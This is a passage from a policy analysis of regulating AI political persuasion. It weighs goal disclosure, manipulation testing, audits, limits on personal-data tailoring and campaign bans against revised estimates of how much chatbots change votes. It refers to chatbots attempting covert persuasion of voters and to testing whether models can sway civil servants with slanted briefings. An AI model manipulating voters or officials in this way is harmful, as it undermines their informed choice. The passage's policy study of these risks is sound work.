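| Disclosing a chatbot's persuasive goal | Honesty and weaker persuasion | Prevents less influence, but is still cheap |
| Testing new models for manipulation | Early notice of new abilities | Still useful, because future models may be more persuasive |
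| Audits of popular assistants | Influence on a very large number of users | Depends on the cost of the audits |
| Limits on using personal data to tailor messages | Privacy and fear of tailored messages | Privacy remains a good reason |
| Ban on all AI in campaigns, or on chatbots discussing politics | Belief that AI easily changes votes | Much weaker |

The decision about audits is the closest. In the earlier example, audits were worth paying for if the chance of a successful attempt at covert persuasion was above 2% a year. If each success did half as much damage, the chance would have to be above 4%. An expert who estimated 8% would still recommend the audits, but one who estimated 3% no longer would.

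Requiring a chatbot to disclose its goal is easier to defend. In the text campaign described earlier, disclosure might cut the number of changed votes from 120 to 60. If voters were half as easy to persuade, it would cut the number from 60 to 30. Few legislatures would pass a law to prevent 30 changed votes per million texts, but voters may also want to know who is trying to persuade them, whether or not the persuasion works.

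Little else supports a ban on all political conversation, and such a ban would deprive voters of a source of facts. Legislators who want to limit tailored messages would do better to cite privacy, since personalisation adds little to persuasion.

The correction might justify stricter rules on testing whether AI can manipulate high-stakes decision-makers. The EU code mentions them as possible targets, but a company that tests its models only on paid members of the public learns little about them. A developer could run the same experiments with civil servants or auditors and measure how far a slanted briefing moves their recommendations. The public is unlikely to demand that officials who believe AI influences only other people take such tests, so the developer or its regulator would have to propose them.
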